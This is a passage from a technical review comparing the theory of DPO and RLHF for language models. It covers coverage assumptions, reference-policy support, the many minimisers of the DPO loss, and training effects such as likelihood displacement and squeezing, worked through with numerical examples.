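Before the theorems appeared, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) pointed out that DPO's convergence depends on which distribution generated the compared responses, which the original DPO paper did not discuss. It also suggested that a dataset fixed in advance was unlikely to cover enough responses for the strongest models. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* studies collecting new comparisons from the policy during training. It finds that, with large enough batches, each round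 brings the policy into a region with better coverage of the target, which makes the next round of data more informative.

Gopalan and colleagues argue that global coverage isn't sufficient for DPO either. Their example has three responses with true rewards equivalent to 1, 2 and 0. The responses are equally likely, so C_glo is 3. The dataset mostly compares the first response with the third, so DPO makes the first more likely. Because the policy has only one parameter, this also makes the second response, which is the best one, less likely. At β = 10, average reward falls from 1 to about 0.97.

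This doesn't contradict Theorem 4.1, because the theorem also assumes a small reward error. The fitted implicit reward is wrong by 3 for the second response relative to the other two, which gives a mean squared error of 2 even after adding the constant that minimizes it. Coverage limits how much a policy can amplify a reward error but doesn't make the error small.

### Whether the comparison is fair

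The RLHF and DPO results differ largely because Theorem 4.2 assumes a bounded reward model for RLHF, while Proposition 4.1 assumes no such bound for DPO. If DPO's implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) were at most B, the density ratio would be at most e^(B/β), and the policy would have to give zero probability to every response outside the reference policy's support.

Global coverage amounts to a bound of this kind, since a density ratio below C_glo means an implicit reward below β log C_glo. Theorem 4.1 therefore gives DPO a guarantee once its implicit reward has an upper limit. Song and colleagues also prove that DPO has the same guarantee as RLHF if a constraint keeps its KL divergence below 2R'/β, which is the idea behind their method HyPO.

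Song and colleagues anticipate an objection to assuming bounded rewards for RLHF but not for DPO, and they defend the difference on practical grounds. Clipping and normalisation keep a reward model's output bounded, but DPO builds its reward from the policy, and they see no natural class of policies for which that reward is bounded for every response. They concede that an unbounded learned reward could make RLHF fail too, but consider it unrealistic for a network to output one.

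RLHF needs the bound R' only for its performance guarantee, since any finite reward keeps the learned policy within the reference policy's support. RLHF's advantage over DPO in staying within that support therefore doesn't depend on developers choosing a sensible clipping range.

Huang and colleagues assume a limit on the difference between the implicit rewards of any two responses, which Song and colleagues avoid doing. They say that earlier analyses of methods like DPO made similar assumptions. They also describe policy classes that satisfy such a limit, each made up of the optimal policies for every reward function in a bounded class. Every policy in such a class stays within the reference policy's support. But these are the policies that RLHF could return, so assuming that DPO chooses from such a class builds RLHF's restriction into DPO. An ordinary language model computes token probabilities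 directly and does not automatically belong to such a class.

Huang and colleagues add that developers can measure the limit and control it directly, for example by clipping. But clipping has different effects in the two methods, which supports Song and colleagues' position. In RLHF, clipping applies to the score of any response the policy generates, including one that appears in no comparison, so it changes the policy that training aims for. In the DPO-like loss that Huang and colleagues use, clipping applies to the gap between two compared responses, so it does not constrain the probability of y3, which is not in the loss. To enforce the limit they assume, developers would have to remove the policies that violate it from the policy class, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard in practice.

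The separation can disappear if both methods use the same set of rewards. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO have the same solution when the class of reward models matches the class of implicit rewards. The result assumes exact optimisation and policy classes that contain the relevant optima, but it holds for any amount of data and any coverage. The equivalence cannot extend to every DPO minimiser when π_ref rules a response out, since no finite reward makes (0.146, 0.054, 0.8) the RLHF solution. Within the support, however, the result means that poor coverage alone does not make RLHF better than DPO. The methods must also differ in the rewards they can represent or in how well they optimise.

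*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* reaches the compatible conclusion that, with exact optimisation, either method can outperform the other, depending on whether the reward class or the policy class is too limited. If a theorem restricts only one of these classes, that assumption therefore partly determines which method performs better.

Swamy and colleagues think Song and colleagues' argument explains only part of RLHF's better practical results. Adding a reverse KL penalty to DPO doesn't completely close the gap, and some methods with no explicit penalty for leaving π_ref do well on benchmarks. In their own summarisation experiments, they trained a reward model on the same preference data and from the same starting checkpoint as DPO. They sampled 25 responses per prompt from the policy, picked the best and worst with the reward model, and trained on those pairs with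 the DPO loss. This did better than ordinary DPO, although both used the same loss, form of regularisation and settings. The result limits how much of RLHF's advantage coverage can explain, but the experiment measured only performance, not whether DPO leaves the support.

Song and colleagues exclude infinite rewards because a real network would not output them, but the same reasoning weakens their counterexample. Proposition 4.1 requires y3 to have a reference probability of exactly zero, which a real language model would not give it. The comparison therefore pairs a realistic reward model with an idealised reference policy.

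## Language models, whose reference policy rules no response out

The counterexamples from Xu and colleagues and from Song and colleagues require a probability of exactly zero. An ordinary language model never assigns one, because its softmax exponentiates each token's score and an exponential is never zero. Wu and colleagues point out that the only exceptions occur when the developer masks some tokens or the decoding rules cut off unlikely ones.

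For language models, those counterexamples apply only to responses so rare that nobody would ever see the reference policy produce them. In the bounded-reward example, β = 1 and the true rewards of y1 and y2 are 1 and 0. The policy (0.146, 0.054, 0.8) has the right ratio between y1 and y2 but produces y3 80% of the time. Suppose that y3 has a true reward of 0 and a tiny reference probability, that π_ref splits the remaining probability evenly between y1 and y2, and that developers sample unlimited comparisons from π_ref.

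| Reference probability of y3 | KL from π_ref, in nats | DPO loss above its minimum | Reward lead of y3 over y1 that makes this the RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 | no finite lead |
| 10^-9 | 16 | 2.6 × 10^-8 | 21.7 |
| 10^-50 | 92 | 1.4 × 10^-48 | 116 |
| 10^-249 | 458 | 7 × 10^-247 | 574 |

If the reference policy gives y3 a positive probability, the DPO loss has a unique minimum again, but its value for the bad policy hardly changes. When that probability is 10^-9, y3 appears in about one comparison in 500 million, so a dataset of 100,000 pairs has a 0.02% chance of containing it. RLHF's objective, by contrast, is 0.62 at the optimum and about −16 for the bad policy.

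RLHF can still return the same policy if its reward model overrates y3 by enough. y3 needs a reward lead of roughly β log(1/π_ref(y3)), which is about 2 for the 10^-9 response at β = 0.1. If the learned reward is bounded, however, RLHF's optimum can raise the probability of any response, or any group of responses, by a factor of at most exp(2R'/β). With R' = 1 and β = 0.1, a group with a total reference probability of 10^-50 stays below 10^-41. DPO has no such limit on responses that nobody compared. For language models, the two methods therefore differ by this soft limit rather than by a sharp boundary.

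### Thresholds for practical support

Zhang and colleagues replace the cutoff at zero with a threshold ε that applies to single responses. This threshold works badly for long responses, because even fluent ones are very unlikely.

Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of reasoning traces, which is the inverse of the typical probability per token. On competition problems that only the starting model had solved, that model gave DeepSeek-R1's traces a perplexity of 1.24, close to the minimum of 1. But a 500-token trace with that perplexity has a probability of about 10^-47. Ten tokens of gibberish with a probability of 10^-4 each have a joint probability of 10^-40, so an ε low enough to include the fluent trace also includes the gibberish.

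Wu and colleagues avoid this by applying the threshold to a group of responses. They count a question as accessible if the total probability of all its correct answers exceeds ε. They calculate these probabilities under the actual decoding settings, including the temperature and any truncation. Training can then raise correct answers from negligible to observable probability without changing the formal support, an effect they call empirical support diffusion.

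Nobody can compute that total for a real model, so their experiments check whether a correct answer appears among n samples. If correct answers have a total probability of s, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. At s = 10^-4, the question counts as supported 56% of the time with 8,192 samples but only 2.5% of the time with 256. The boundary therefore depends on the number of samples. It also depends on how researchers group responses. A checker makes the grouping obvious for maths problems, but for open-ended prompts researchers have to choose the groups, such as all answers in the wrong language.

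If developers use truncated decoding, which cuts off unlikely tokens, to sample responses for comparison, the sampling distribution μ gives exactly zero probability to many responses that π_ref allows. The DPO loss is still well defined because it uses the untruncated probabilities, but it contains no information about those responses.

### A coverage constant of 10^249

If a softmax reference policy has a maximum response length, there are finitely many responses and each has positive probability. The policy therefore always satisfies global coverage, which Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO requires, for some constant C.

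The constant C is far too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^53, or about 10^249, responses of 53 tokens. Their probabilities sum to at most one, so the least likely response has a reference probability of at most 10^-249. An unrestricted policy class includes the policy that always gives this response, and its density ratio is at least 10^249. The ratio is even larger unless π_ref is uniform. Keeping the guarantee's C√ε below 1 would require a mean squared error ε below 10^-498.

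RLHF's guarantee under partial coverage has nearly the same problem in its published form. With R' = 1 and β = 0.1, it accounts for every policy within 20 nats of π_ref. Such a policy can give a response about 3.5% of the time even if π_ref gives it with probability 10^-249, so the partial-coverage constant is still above 10^247.

The tighter limit of exp(2R'/β) on the exact RLHF solution avoids this problem. If the true reward also stays between −R' and R', the same limit applies to the truly optimal policy and can replace the partial-coverage constant in the proof. The guarantee then no longer depends on the number of possible responses. Ignoring constant factors, it is informative at β = 1 once the mean squared error falls below about 0.02, but at β = 0.1 the error would have to be below 4 × 10^-18. RLHF's theoretical advantage for language models therefore depends on a large β, a tight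 limit on the reward and nearly exact optimisation.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* describes DPO's dependence on coverage of the whole policy class as inherent, even when the true reward is bounded. It measures coverage relative to the distribution that generated the data, so a π_ref that is positive everywhere does not help if the data come from another distribution. Developers often cannot compute the distribution that generated their data. For example, the UltraFeedback dataset contains responses from GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available to the people training smaller models on it. The paper also criticizes RLHF, because both methods treat the learned reward as exact and may choose a response with a slightly higher estimated reward over one whose reward is much more certain.

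### When DPO is exact

With ideal data, DPO returns RLHF's optimal policy. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards, the policy can be any distribution, and developers have unlimited comparisons. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss then has a single minimiser if both μ and π_ref give every response a positive probability. As in the uniqueness proof for IPO, the curvature for each pair of responses is proportional to μ(y)μ(y'), and therefore positive. RLHF's optimal policy for the true reward minimises the DPO loss, so it is that minimiser.

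The same proof shows why the result offers little protection in practice. If μ produces each of two responses once in 10^50 attempts, the pair contributes a curvature of order 10^-100. The loss still has a unique minimum, but it is almost flat in the directions that move a policy towards such responses.

With finite data, the DPO loss is exactly flat in most of those directions, because 100,000 comparisons involve at most 200,000 responses. Kim and colleagues describe this as a plateau over the responses that π_ref can produce but the data distribution cannot. Because their analysis averages over all possible judgements, the plateau does not come from noisy labels. They also divide responses into regions according to whether π_ref can produce them, whether the data distribution can produce them, and whether their reward is high. For language models, the regions outside π_ref's support are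 empty, so the remaining problem lies entirely within that support.

### Disjoint pairs with a parameter for each response

The policy is this free on the disjoint pairs that Fisch and colleagues analyse, even though π_ref gives every response a positive probability. Their Proposition 1 follows from looking at each pair separately. If h_i is the log-ratio h for pair i, the DPO loss is the average of log(1 + e^(−βh_i)) over the pairs. Each h_i can vary independently because no response belongs to two pairs and each response has its own parameter. The loss therefore approaches its minimum of zero only if every h_i goes to infinity, whatever β is.

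Corollary 1 follows because, when the reference probabilities are positive, an infinite h_i requires only that the rejected response have zero probability and the preferred response have any positive probability.

A softmax can approach these minimisers but never reach them, since it can't output an exact zero. At β = 0.1, reducing the loss on a pair to 0.01 takes an h of about 46, which makes the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one 10^20 times higher than under π_ref. Suppose both responses have reference probabilities of 10^-47, like the 500-token trace above. The following policies all have the same loss:

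| Change from π_ref | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response dominates | 0.5 | 5 × 10^-21 |
| Preferred response rises | 10^-27 | 10^-47 |
| Rejected response falls | 10^-47 | 10^-67 |
| Both fall | 10^-57 | 10^-77 |

In every row except the top one, almost all the probability is on responses outside the dataset. The same is true of π_ref, which gives the pair a total probability of 2 × 10^-47. This is normal for long responses and doesn't indicate failure. The corollary is worrying because the loss is the same whether the policy puts that probability on good answers or on gibberish.

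Fisch and colleagues compare this setting to language models, and the comparison is fair when it comes to fitting the labels. But a language model has no separate parameter for each response, so changing the probability of one response changes others. The architecture and optimiser therefore influence which minimiser training approaches. Fisch and colleagues examine this with a simple bag-of-words model, in which DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response.

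### The same freedom with conflicting labels

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) use linear algebra in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* to show that the freedom does not depend on one-sided labels. They write each comparison as a vector with one entry for every possible prompt-response pair. The entry is +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for all others. Stacking these vectors gives a matrix Q, and the loss depends on the policy only through the product of Q with the vector of log density ratios. Any change to the log-ratios that Q maps to zero, meaning a change in its null space, therefore leaves the loss the same. With 100,000 comparisons, Q has at most 100,000 independent rows but more than 10^249 columns, so its null space is enormous. The argument covers any convex loss on the log-ratios, including DPO and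 IPO.

Their Proposition 1 states that infinitely many minimisers assign probability to responses outside the dataset if every prompt has at least one uncompared response and the null space contains a nonzero change that affects only compared responses. To prove this, they apply such a change so that at least one compared response becomes less likely, then adjust the uncompared responses until the probabilities sum to one.

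Any dataset satisfies the condition on the null space, although Rafailov and colleagues consider it harder to satisfy and suggest that conflicting preferences can satisfy it. The rescaling that moved probability to y3 in the bounded-reward example is a change in the null space of Q, because it adds the same amount to the log-ratio of every compared response, and the +1 and −1 in each row cancel. Conflicting preferences matter because the proof starts from an existing minimiser, and the DPO loss has no minimiser with finite log-ratios when a pair has one-sided labels.

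Their example has one prompt and three responses, with one judgement that y1 beats y2 and one that y2 beats y1. If π_ref gives y1 and y2 equal probability, every policy of the form (a, a, 1 − 2a) with a above zero minimises the DPO loss. They also list (0, 0, 1) as a minimiser. The log-ratio is undefined there, but policies arbitrarily close to it are valid minimisers. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that their own conclusions also follow from this Proposition 1.

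### Policies built from a limited set of features

Later theoretical work obtains positive results for DPO by restricting the policies it can choose. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) assume that the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and is a linear function of d_R known features. Their policies are log-linear, meaning the log-probability of a response is a linear function of d_P features, up to a constant for each prompt. Each policy's parameter vector has length at most B. They also assume that the reference policy and the optimal regularised policy belong to this class.

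For n comparisons, their bounds on the reward lost through estimation are of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, multiplied by factors for how well the comparisons cover the features. If d_R = d_P = d and we ignore constants and coverage, the bounds are equal at n = d/β², which is 100,000 comparisons for 1,000 features and β = 0.1. At 10,000 comparisons, the bounds are 0.32 for RLHF and 1.0 for DPO, while at a million they are 0.03 and 0.01. If the true reward isn't linear, RLHF has an additional error that more data cannot remove, but DPO's additional error can shrink as data accumulate if β is chosen suitably.

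These results require coverage of features rather than responses. A comparison measures the difference between two feature vectors, so 1,000 linearly independent comparisons can determine 1,000 policy parameters, and therefore the probability of every response. The policy can then no longer shift probability to an uncompared response without affecting the compared ones. If the comparisons leave a direction in feature space unmeasured, the coverage factor becomes large and the policy is again ambiguous in that direction.

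The limit B on the parameters also rules out extreme drift in advance. When feature vectors have a length of at most 1, every response has a probability between e^(−2B)/N and e^(2B)/N, where N is the number of possible responses. The density ratio between two policies in the class is therefore at most e^(4B), however large N is. But for a policy to give the same response to a prompt nearly every time, e^(2B) must be about N. For 53-token responses, B must be about 287, which raises the limit on the density ratio to 10^498. A small B gives good coverage but excludes the concentrated distributions that language models often produce.

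Nika and colleagues measure success by average reward alone, so a policy can meet their bound and still be far from π_ref. Their comparison of RLHF and DPO with the reward-maximising policy, π_opt, also needs a term of up to β KL(π_opt‖π_ref). If π_opt always gives a single best response, and that response has probability 10^-47 under π_ref, this term is about 11 at β = 0.1, although the reward only ranges from 0 to 1. They note that the divergence will be moderate if π_opt is close to π_ref.

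### Coverage of the best policy alone

A weaker coverage condition can suffice if the loss is curved enough. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) requires the data to cover only a benchmark policy π*. For DPO with Bradley-Terry preferences, π* is RLHF's optimal policy. The benchmark must belong to the policy class and predict every preference as well as the loss allows. The mean squared error in log-probabilities under π*, after subtracting each prompt's average, must be at most a constant C times the same error under the data. The paper also assumes that all log-probabilities are at most R/4 in absolute value.

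Under these assumptions, KL(π*‖π) goes to zero as the policy's loss approaches its minimum. This limits drift towards responses that π* rarely gives. If π puts a share q of its probability on a group of responses that π* almost never gives, the divergence is at least about −log(1 − q), so q can be at most about 10% when the divergence is 0.1.

The bound becomes weaker as C grows and as the curvature of the loss falls, and for DPO the curvature falls exponentially as R grows. A distribution over 10^249 responses must give at least one of them a log-probability of −573 or lower, so R has to be at least 2,293. At β = 0.1, the logistic curve at a log-ratio gap that large has a slope of about 10^-100. The condition on C looks mild, but the number of responses has reappeared in the curvature. (The theorem needs this curvature only on average near the benchmark, so the worst case need not occur.)

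In the three-response example, a policy can have nearly the minimum DPO loss and still be far from π*. When y3 has a reference probability of 10^-9, the policy that responds with y3 80% of the time is within 2.6 × 10^-8 of the minimum loss, yet KL(π*‖π) is log 5, or 1.6 nats. A similar policy would also be close to the minimum under IPO, only about 10^-6 above it with a penalty weight of 1, because comparisons involving y3 are just as rare. This holds even though IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, which Agarwal and colleagues count as a major advantage.

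In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a 770-million-parameter summarisation model had an average log-ratio gap of 73 after DPO training and 4.7 after IPO training, with curvatures of 0.00066 and 2 respectively. They use this result to reconcile their positive theorem with reports that DPO moves probability away from the responses in the data. The theorem requires R to stay moderate, and DPO has no term that keeps it moderate.

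### When the reward or policy class is too small

When π_ref is positive everywhere and comparisons sampled from it are unlimited, support does not explain any difference between DPO and RLHF. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* studies this case, assuming exact optimisation and Bradley-Terry preferences, and compares the two methods' policies by the true value of RLHF's objective.

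| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| yes | no | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| no | yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| no | no | equal if the classes correspond exactly; otherwise either can win |

When the policy class is too small but the reward class is not, RLHF learns the right reward and then finds the best available policy for it. DPO instead fits the closest available implicit reward, as in the example from Gopalan and colleagues. Collecting new comparisons from the policy during training does not always close the gap between DPO and RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to make online DPO approximate RLHF's objective. When both classes are too small but correspond exactly to each other, online DPO can outperform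 both RLHF and standard DPO.

The paper also explains why a language model's policy class is more likely to be too small than a reward class of the same size. The optimal policy chooses each token y_t in proportion to

π_ref(y_t | context) exp(q(y_t)/β).

For the final token, q is the reward of the whole response. For an earlier token, it is

q(y_t) = β log E[exp(q(next token)/β)],

where π_ref chooses the next token. To get an early token right, the policy must therefore anticipate how π_ref would complete the response and what reward each completion would earn. The reward model only has to judge finished responses. An inexact policy can consequently drift for reasons that no amount of coverage would fix.

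### A reference policy that ranks the pair wrongly

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy ranks the two responses in every pair as people do. Write δ for log π(y_w) − log π(y_l). The closed-form solution gives

δ_optimal = δ_ref + (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β,

so their condition fails if π_ref favours the rejected response too strongly for the reward gap to overcome. They conclude that RLHF then stops at this optimum, while DPO pursues an ever larger improvement over π_ref.

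The two methods can agree even when this condition fails. Suppose π_ref gives the better response a probability of 0.01 and the worse one 0.99, with a true reward gap of 1 and β = 1. RLHF's optimal policy gives the better response 2.7% of the time. With enough labels, 73% favour the better response, and the DPO loss is smallest at the same 2.7%. DPO pushes the preferred response's probability towards 1 only when all the labels agree, and RLHF would then do the same if its reward model fitted the labels exactly. In effect, the theorem compares RLHF under the true reward with DPO on labels that all agree.

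Their observation about weak gradients is more relevant to practical support. DPO weights the gradient for each pair by σ(−β(δ − δ_ref)), which shrinks as δ rises above δ_ref, even if the policy still favours the rejected response. Suppose δ_ref is −100, as it would be if the preferred and rejected responses were each 500 tokens long and had perplexities of about 1.52 and 1.24. At β = 0.1, once δ reaches −54, the loss on the pair has fallen to 0.01 and the gradient weight to about 1% of its maximum, but the rejected response is still about 10^23 times likelier than the preferred one.

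Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for the policies that improve on π_ref but still favour the rejected response. The DPO loss can therefore be low when the preferred response remains outside practical support, and also when the trained policy often gives a preferred response that π_ref would never have produced.

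## Where probability goes during DPO training

The DPO loss has many minimisers, but training starts at π_ref and follows the gradient towards one of them. If every response has its own parameter, a response with zero probability under π_ref stays at zero throughout training. In a language model, however, responses share parameters, so training can shift probability to responses that are absent from the preference data.

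### One free score per response

Suppose the policy is a softmax over a separate score s(y) for each response. The normalising sum cancels in the loss, so the log-ratio h for a pair is

h = (s(y_w) − s(y_l)) − (s_ref(y_w) − s_ref(y_l)).

The derivative of the loss is −βσ(−βh) with respect to s(y_w), +βσ(−βh) with respect to s(y_l), and zero with respect to every other score. A gradient step therefore raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected response's score by the same amount, and does not change the others. A response with zero probability has a score of minus infinity, and its score stays there after the step.

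For this kind of policy, gradient descent in the example from Xu and colleagues therefore moves from (0.5, 0.5, 0) towards (1, 0, 0), which is also the limit of the RLHF solutions. It never approaches (0.1, 0, 0.9), although both policies minimise the loss. If judges prefer y1 only 73% of the time and β = 1, training ends at (0.731, 0.269, 0), which is again the RLHF optimum.

Responses that nobody compared can still gain probability through renormalisation. Let the preferred response start at 0.05, the rejected one at 0.45 and all the others together at 0.5. After the two scores have moved by t, the unnormalised weights are 0.05e^t, 0.45e^(−t) and 0.5. With β = 0.1, training passes through these points:

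| e^t | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.625 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

The unseen share peaks at 0.625, when the preferred and rejected responses are equally likely, and then falls towards zero. If the preferred response starts out at least as likely as the rejected one, the unseen share falls from the first step.

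If the unseen responses start with a total probability of u, renormalisation can make each of them at most 1/u times as likely as before, because their weights stay fixed and the sum of all weights cannot drop below u. In the example, that limit is a factor of two. If the only seen responses are two 500-token responses with probabilities around 10^-47, u is practically 1, so renormalisation can barely raise the probability of any unseen response.

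With many pairs, each step still adds to one score what it takes from another, so the average score of the compared responses never changes. The final policy is the one RLHF would return for a reward model that gives every unseen response the plain average of the compared responses' fitted rewards. That is a cautious guess about responses with no data. A policy that moves far towards such responses must therefore have got there through shared parameters. (Even shared parameters cannot lift an exact zero that comes from a mask on certain tokens, if the mask stays in place.)

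### Why both responses in a pair can become less likely

Developers often find that DPO lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. Part of this is arithmetic. If responses come from π_ref, the average of their log-ratios is

E_{π_ref}[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = −KL(π_ref‖π),

which is never positive. Any change to the policy therefore lowers the average log-probability of fresh samples from π_ref. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.73, 0.27), for instance, adds 0.38 to one log-probability and subtracts 0.62 from the other.

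*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a stronger version of this argument, which concludes that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. Song and colleagues point out that this version assumes the preferred responses have the same distribution as samples from π_ref. This is roughly true if developers built π_ref by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If they instead sampled both responses in each pair from π_ref, the identity limits only the average over both responses, and the preferred response's probability can rise as long as the rejected one's falls further.

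The same identity holds for RLHF, so a drop in the probability of compared responses does not show that a policy is leaving the support of π_ref. Whether it is leaving depends on which responses gain probability.

### A policy that counts words

Fisch and colleagues answer that question for a bag-of-words policy, which draws each token independently from one distribution over the vocabulary. Each token i has a score θ_i, and the probability of a response depends only on how often each token occurs in it. Let Δ_i be the number of times token i appears in the preferred response minus the number of times it appears in the rejected one. If the two responses have equal length, every gradient step moves the scores in the direction of Δ. If the scores also start at zero, then θ_i = τΔ_i throughout training, where τ keeps growing.

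Take a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and two ten-token responses that differ in one place, where the preferred response has "good" and the rejected one has "bad". The nine other tokens are all different from one another. Training raises the score of "good", lowers that of "bad" and leaves the other 998 alone. With β = 0.1 and a uniform start:

| Share of "good" among tokens | Preferred response | Rejected response | "good" ten times | DPO loss |
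|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10^-30 | 10^-30 | 10^-30 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10^-29 | 3 × 10^-33 | 10^-10 | 0.33 |
| 0.91 | 4 × 10^-37 | 4 × 10^-45 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

By the last row, the policy produces a string of ten identical words 39% of the time. The reference policy would have produced that string once in 10^30 attempts, and it appeared in none of the preference comparisons. The loss has fallen steadily throughout, even though the preferred response is now more than two million times less likely than at the start.

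Fisch and colleagues prove two general statements about this policy. Proposition 2 gives an upper bound on the preferred response's probability and shows that the bound never rises during training. The bound starts at 1, far above the real probability, so the response can become likelier for a while, as it does in the second row. Proposition 3 concerns the string that repeats the token with the largest Δ_i, and shows that the preferred response keeps losing ground to it. (The printed equation has probabilities where it needs their logarithms.)

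The damage depends on how similar the two responses are. If the ten tokens of the preferred response had nothing in common with those of the rejected one, all ten would gain equally, and the probability of the preferred response would rise from 10^-30 towards 10^-10. Its upper bound would then stay at 1, contrary to Proposition 2 as printed, under which it must strictly decrease. Fisch and colleagues therefore conclude that early stopping has to compromise between similar pairs, where training soon does harm, and distinct pairs, which need more training.

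The example exaggerates how far the change spreads, because a real language model chooses each token in context and can learn to write "good" in one position without writing it everywhere. But it still shows that plain gradient descent on one ordinary preference pair can move a policy with shared parameters outside the practical support of π_ref well before the loss is near zero.

### Likelihood displacement

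In a neural language model, a token's score is the dot product of the hidden state, which the network computes from the context, and a vector belonging to that token. If training changes the hidden state, every token's score changes. For a pair of one-token responses with vectors v_w and v_l, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction v_w − v_l, so the score of any other token with vector v changes in proportion to v · (v_w − v_l).

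The preferred token need not gain the most. Suppose a model can answer an unsafe request in three ways, and that each vector has one coordinate for refusing and one for politeness:

| Response | Vector | Change in score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (preferred) | (2, 1) | 0 | 45% | 25% |
| Blunt refusal (rejected) | (2.5, 0) | −1.25 | 45% | 7% |
| Polite compliance | (−2, 1.5) | +2.5 | 10% | 68% |

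The two refusals have so much in common that their difference, (−0.5, 1), points away from refusing and towards politeness. Training to prefer one refusal over another thus makes the model comply. At β = 0.1 the loss has only fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. (Training the token vectors as well would add the free-score effect, which favours the preferred response.)

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the drop in the preferred response's probability, and shows that it can do serious harm in real models. Training a language model on preference pairs to refuse unsafe prompts could move probability from the preferred refusals to responses with the opposite meaning. The paper traces the effect to pairs whose two responses are similar, as measured by the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which is computed from the model's hidden embeddings. Filtering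 out pairs with high scores prevented the failure, which is good evidence that similar pairs cause it.

In the table, compliance starts at 10%, so the probability stays well inside the support, but nothing in the mechanism requires this. If compliance had started at 10^-9 and each refusal at about one half, compliance would make up half of the model's output once the hidden state had moved about eight times as far. The loss at that point would still be 0.31. The push depends on the direction of a response's vector, not on how rarely π_ref produces the response.

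### The squeezing effect

In 2024, Ren and Sutherland described another route, which they named the squeezing effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* summarises it as DPO lowering the probability of every response except the one in which the model is most confident.

The cause is the gradient of the softmax. Lowering the log-probability of a token lowers its own score in proportion to 1 − π_l, where π_l is its probability, and raises the score of every other token j in proportion to π_j. Likely tokens therefore gain more than unlikely ones. Raising the log-probability of a preferred token in the same context has the opposite effect on the remaining tokens, so the two effects cancel. This is why the unseen scores did not change when each response had a single score.

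The cancellation ends where the two responses diverge. From that point on, the model predicts the rejected response's tokens in contexts that do not occur in the preferred response, and there the push is only downwards. Suppose four tokens are possible in such a context, and that many small steps lower the rejected token's own score by 5:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 60% | 98% |
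| Second | 30% | 1.5% |
| Third | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Rejected | 0.1% | 0.00002% |

The most likely token gained 38 percentage points. The rejected token started at only 0.1%, so nearly all of that gain came from tokens that no judge had criticised. Once the rejected token's probability is negligible, another token gains only if its probability exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities. That sum is 0.46 at the start of this example, so only the most likely token gains.

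Squeezing moves a policy away from the dataset but not out of the reference policy's support. It concentrates probability on continuations that π_ref already favoured and makes rare ones rarer. This works against the drift in the bag-of-words example, where the winner was a string π_ref would never have written. Squeezing can still lower the probability of the preferred response, because updating the parameters for one context also changes predictions in others.

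*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies vision-language models, also finds that the effect is worst for "easy negatives", rejected responses that were already unlikely. The loss on a pair with an easy negative is small, but the gradient from the rejected response remains disproportionately large and noisy. DPO's weighting does little to prevent this early in training, because every pair starts with the same weight, whether the rejected response has a probability of 0.1 or 10^-50.

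*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why DPO often works better on responses sampled from the model being trained. Rejected responses sampled this way tend to have high probability under the model, so DPO has probability to remove when it pushes them down. The thesis reports that squeezing weakened and other responses lost probability more slowly when extra training data made the rejected responses more likely before DPO began.

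*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation based on the curvature of the loss. Ordinary gradient descent shrinks the gap between the model's probabilities and their targets, and shrinks it fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. Pushing away from a rejected response reverses the sign of the update, so the gap grows fastest in those same directions. The paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. In both, the preferred response loses probability, but that probability can go to different places. Squeezing moves it to whatever was already most likely, whereas a shift in the hidden state moves it to whatever resembles the difference between the preferred and rejected responses.

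### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) object that Xu and colleagues compare only the endpoints of DPO and PPO, without explaining how training reaches a bad endpoint. Their paper, *3D-Properties*, describes three properties of DPO training: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, DPO then degrades into merely suppressing rejected responses, and probability disperses over unseen responses.

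Yan and colleagues start from the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to π⁺, the probability of the preferred response, and π⁻, the probability of the rejected one. The derivative for π⁻ is −π⁺/π⁻ times the derivative for π⁺. If β is below 1, then as π⁻ approaches zero, the derivative for π⁻ goes to infinity and the derivative for π⁺ goes to zero. They infer from this that DPO loses its ability to steer the preferred response.

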